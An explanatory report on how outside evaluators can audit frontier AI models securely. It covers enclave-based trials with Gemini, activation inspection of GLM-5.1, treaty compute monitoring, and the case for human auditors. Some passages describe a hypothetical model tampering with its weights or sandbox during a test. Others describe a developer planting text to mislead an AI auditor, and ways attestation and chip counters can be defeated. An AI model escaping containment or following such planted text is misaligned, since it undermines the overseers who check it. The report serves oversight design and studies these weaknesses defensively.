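Code is difficult to approve when it contains trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose that each side show most of its code and black out the rest. A checking tool confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers. The list excludes any function that could send data out of the machine. AVERI could then approve Google's code without learning how Gemini works.

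The trial didn't fully achieve this. Gemini's software depends on Google's own private functions, and replacing them all with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that it couldn't inspect all of the code. Google publishes the source code and reference values for the Confidential Space operating system, but outsiders can't reproduce the builds because they take private signing keys as inputs. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

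These gaps matter more than in an ordinary rental, because Google owned the model, the cloud service and the building. The evaluators wanted to keep their prompts from the company that was vouching for the machine. Google's staff also had physical custody of the server, and memory interposers have extracted keys from TDX machines. Isaac and colleagues say that Google "cannot see" the prompts, but that claim is too strong if Google itself deliberately attacks the machine. The trial gives much better protection against accidents, such as a log of prompts that later ends up in training data.

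An evaluator could ask to audit Gemini on a rival company's cloud instead of Google's. Google would then have to trust the rival with Gemini's weights, so the risk would move from the evaluator to Google.

The technical report gives no scores, number of prompts or running times. Its figure for the system's overhead, less than 5 per cent, comes from a 2023 article by NVIDIA. The trial's main achievement was getting organisations with real secrets to agree to put them in the same machine. The trial provides no new evidence about how safe Gemini is.

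The procedure also doesn't show that the tested model is the one Google's customers use. It ends when the machine releases the results and shuts down, and it has no equivalent of the last step in Schnabl and colleagues' protocol. A hospital that uses Gemini through Google's API still has to trust Google to provide the model that AVERI tested.

Trask and colleagues also speculate that attestation could contain a dangerous model during a test. They write that if the model tampered with its weights or sandbox, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. But boot measurements stay the same when software is changed after boot, so the designers would have to add runtime measurement and a way to stop the machine.

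### Looking inside a 744-billion-parameter model

Both projects used black-box testing, which examines only a model's answers. A model may have abilities that it doesn't show in its answers, or keep dangerous knowledge that its developer tried to remove. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that outside evaluators need to examine a model's internal workings to find such risks.

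Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels where Tlaie worked, designed a system for doing this without giving the evaluator the weights. Its software can record a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model calculates while processing text. It can also change those numbers so the evaluator can see how the answer changes, and record which parts of the model handle which inputs. A controlled exit limits which results the evaluator may take away.

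Pour Demain tested the approach on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, spread over eight H200 GPUs in confidential mode. It ran the test on Tinfoil's platform and used vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that confidential mode added 33 to 38 per cent to the running time. Their detailed figures put GLM-5.1 at the lower end, 33.4 per cent. The upper figure comes from a second set of timings, for a model they don't name:

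| Setup | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Added time | Added time for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vLLM | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| vLLM without recorded instructions | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| The same, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The GPU performs hundreds of operations to generate one token, and the main processor has to start them. The model server vLLM normally saves time by recording the whole sequence once and replaying it with a single instruction. But the tool vllm-lens runs a short piece of Python code after each layer of the model, and a replayed recording skips that code. vllm-lens therefore turns recording off, and the processor has to start each operation separately.

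In confidential mode, the GPU calculates at nearly full speed, but encryption slows its communication with the CPU. Sending hundreds of separate messages per token makes this delay much larger. The second row of the table confirms this explanation, because turning off recording accounts for most of the added time even without vllm-lens.

The timings also show that confidential mode adds less delay than turning off recording. Turning off recording made the unnamed model about 3.6 times slower even without confidential mode. With vllm-lens and confidential mode together, the model took almost five times as long as with ordinary vLLM. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off recording only for the layers the evaluator wants to examine, which would reduce both delays, but nobody had built this when they posted in June 2026.

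The test shows that such an inspection is fast enough to be practical. Whether it can keep a developer's weights secret is harder to establish, because activations reveal much more than a score does. Suppose one step of a model multiplies a list of n numbers, x, by a table of weights, W, to get a new list, y:

y = Wx

An evaluator who obtained n independent pairs of x and y could calculate every number in W. In a large model n is typically in the thousands, so an unrestricted recording of a few long documents might be enough. The controlled exit has to block such recordings while letting through the results the evaluator needs.

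*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes a standard interface that would give evaluators useful signals but not the raw weights. According to the paper, the underlying confidential hardware is ready for production, but the interface still needs to be built and tested.

### What regulators could require now

An Illinois law signed in July will require frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo independent compliance audits starting in January 2028 and to publish summaries, according to MINT's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI, which supported the bill, argues that credible audits need deep and secure access to information that companies don't publish.

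A regulator that wanted to tie an audit to the model in service would find little to build on at the largest providers. *Beyond Training* examined documents from four of them, dated 22 May 2026:

| Provider | Attested machines for customers to rent | Attested inference through its AI model API |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | None documented | No |
| OpenAI | None documented | No |

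The survey gives partial credit only to Google, for its confidential virtual machines and attestation service. It also found that none of the providers with evaluation services signs the results, so a customer has to trust whoever reports a score.

Cryptographic proofs could in theory replace the trusted hardware. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer could show, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced an answer. *Beyond Training* says that this works for small models but is far too slow for the largest ones, and lists it among methods expected to need another five to ten years of research.

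The survey rates 15 of the 20 mechanisms as having a commercial basis today. Most importantly, it rates none as adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the AI system itself. These ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms and agreed exactly on five.

### Proposals for treaties

Under a treaty to limit AI training, the opponent would be the country that owns the machines. Inspectors would need to know how much computing it had used and for what. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an earlier survey by the same researcher, found that the mechanisms treaties need most are also the least developed.

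One option is a meter inside the chip that counts its calculations. NVIDIA's H100 already has performance counters, but they are meant for finding faults, and firmware can access them, so an owner might falsify the count. A stronger design puts a separate processor in a sealed case, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. The survey cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years for enough of it to reach data centres. During that time, chip manufacturing may spread to more countries, which would make the hardware harder to require.

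The survey argues that treaty hardware should make tampering visible, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspections are meant to do for nuclear material, but doesn't have to resist every attack. This standard is sensible where inspectors can visit the machines. Attestation alone doesn't meet it, because the interposer attacks on current processors leave the signed reports looking normal. Even with perfect chips, inspectors would need another way to find undeclared machines.

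Some signs of undeclared training are easier to collect. Cloud providers already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. In one set of tests, software identified AI training from such data with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody had systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise their work. Electricity use can reveal a large data centre, but it can't be used to tell AI training from a climate simulation.

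*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers chips with a model's weights built permanently into the circuits. Such a chip could run nothing else, but it would be too inflexible for an industry that replaces its models so often. The paper suggests trusted execution environments (TEEs) as a possible way to get close to the same result, by making it impossible to run dangerous software undetected.

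The forum post *Auditor in a box* suggests using a trusted language model inside an attested machine as the auditor. The model could read both sides' secrets and release only its verdict. This avoids defining the whole audit in advance as a fixed calculation, but both sides would depend on the model's judgement. A developer could plant text in its own files to mislead the model, and attestation wouldn't reveal the error.

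### The case for people over enclaves

Much of what makes an audit useful has little to do with hardware. Trask and colleagues say that computing overhead is no longer the main obstacle to double-blind evaluations. Legal agreements, code review and coordination between people are the slow parts, so an auditor without a lawyer or engineer available gains little from a faster enclave.

Enclaves also suit tests agreed in advance better than exploratory testing or compliance audits. The machine runs only code that both sides have approved, so an evaluator who wants to follow up a strange answer with a new test may need another round of review. An auditor working inside the company could run that test the same afternoon. That auditor could also interview staff, read earlier test results and ask why managers released a model despite a warning. A compliance audit depends heavily on such records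 and decisions, which a score from an enclave doesn't reveal.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published it with support from Google. RUSI makes two recommendations that don't require an enclave. The first is that security concerns shouldn't stop evaluations that are critical to safety. The second is that developers, evaluators and governments should use the same definitions of black-box, grey-box and white-box access, so that all sides know what an evaluator has been able to examine.

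But the developer usually chooses who gets access, which weakens audits done by people. According to Trask and colleagues, direct access to the most advanced models' weights tends to go to evaluators with close ties to the developer, such as its own employees. McCann-Sayles and Verma add that even government institutes get varying levels of access, which can be too little. A law can give auditors a right of entry, but they also need enough time and expertise to use it. Auditors can also leak a company's secrets, so a developer has some reason to prefer a machine that releases only approved results.

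For most audits, a regulator with a limited budget should therefore pay for skilled staff and secure their access first. An enclave is worth the extra work when the questions are too sensitive to show the developer, as with a government's tests of hacking ability, or when the two sides are rivals. It can also let a hospital check, each time it connects, that the model answering it is the one the auditor tested, which no visiting auditor can guarantee.
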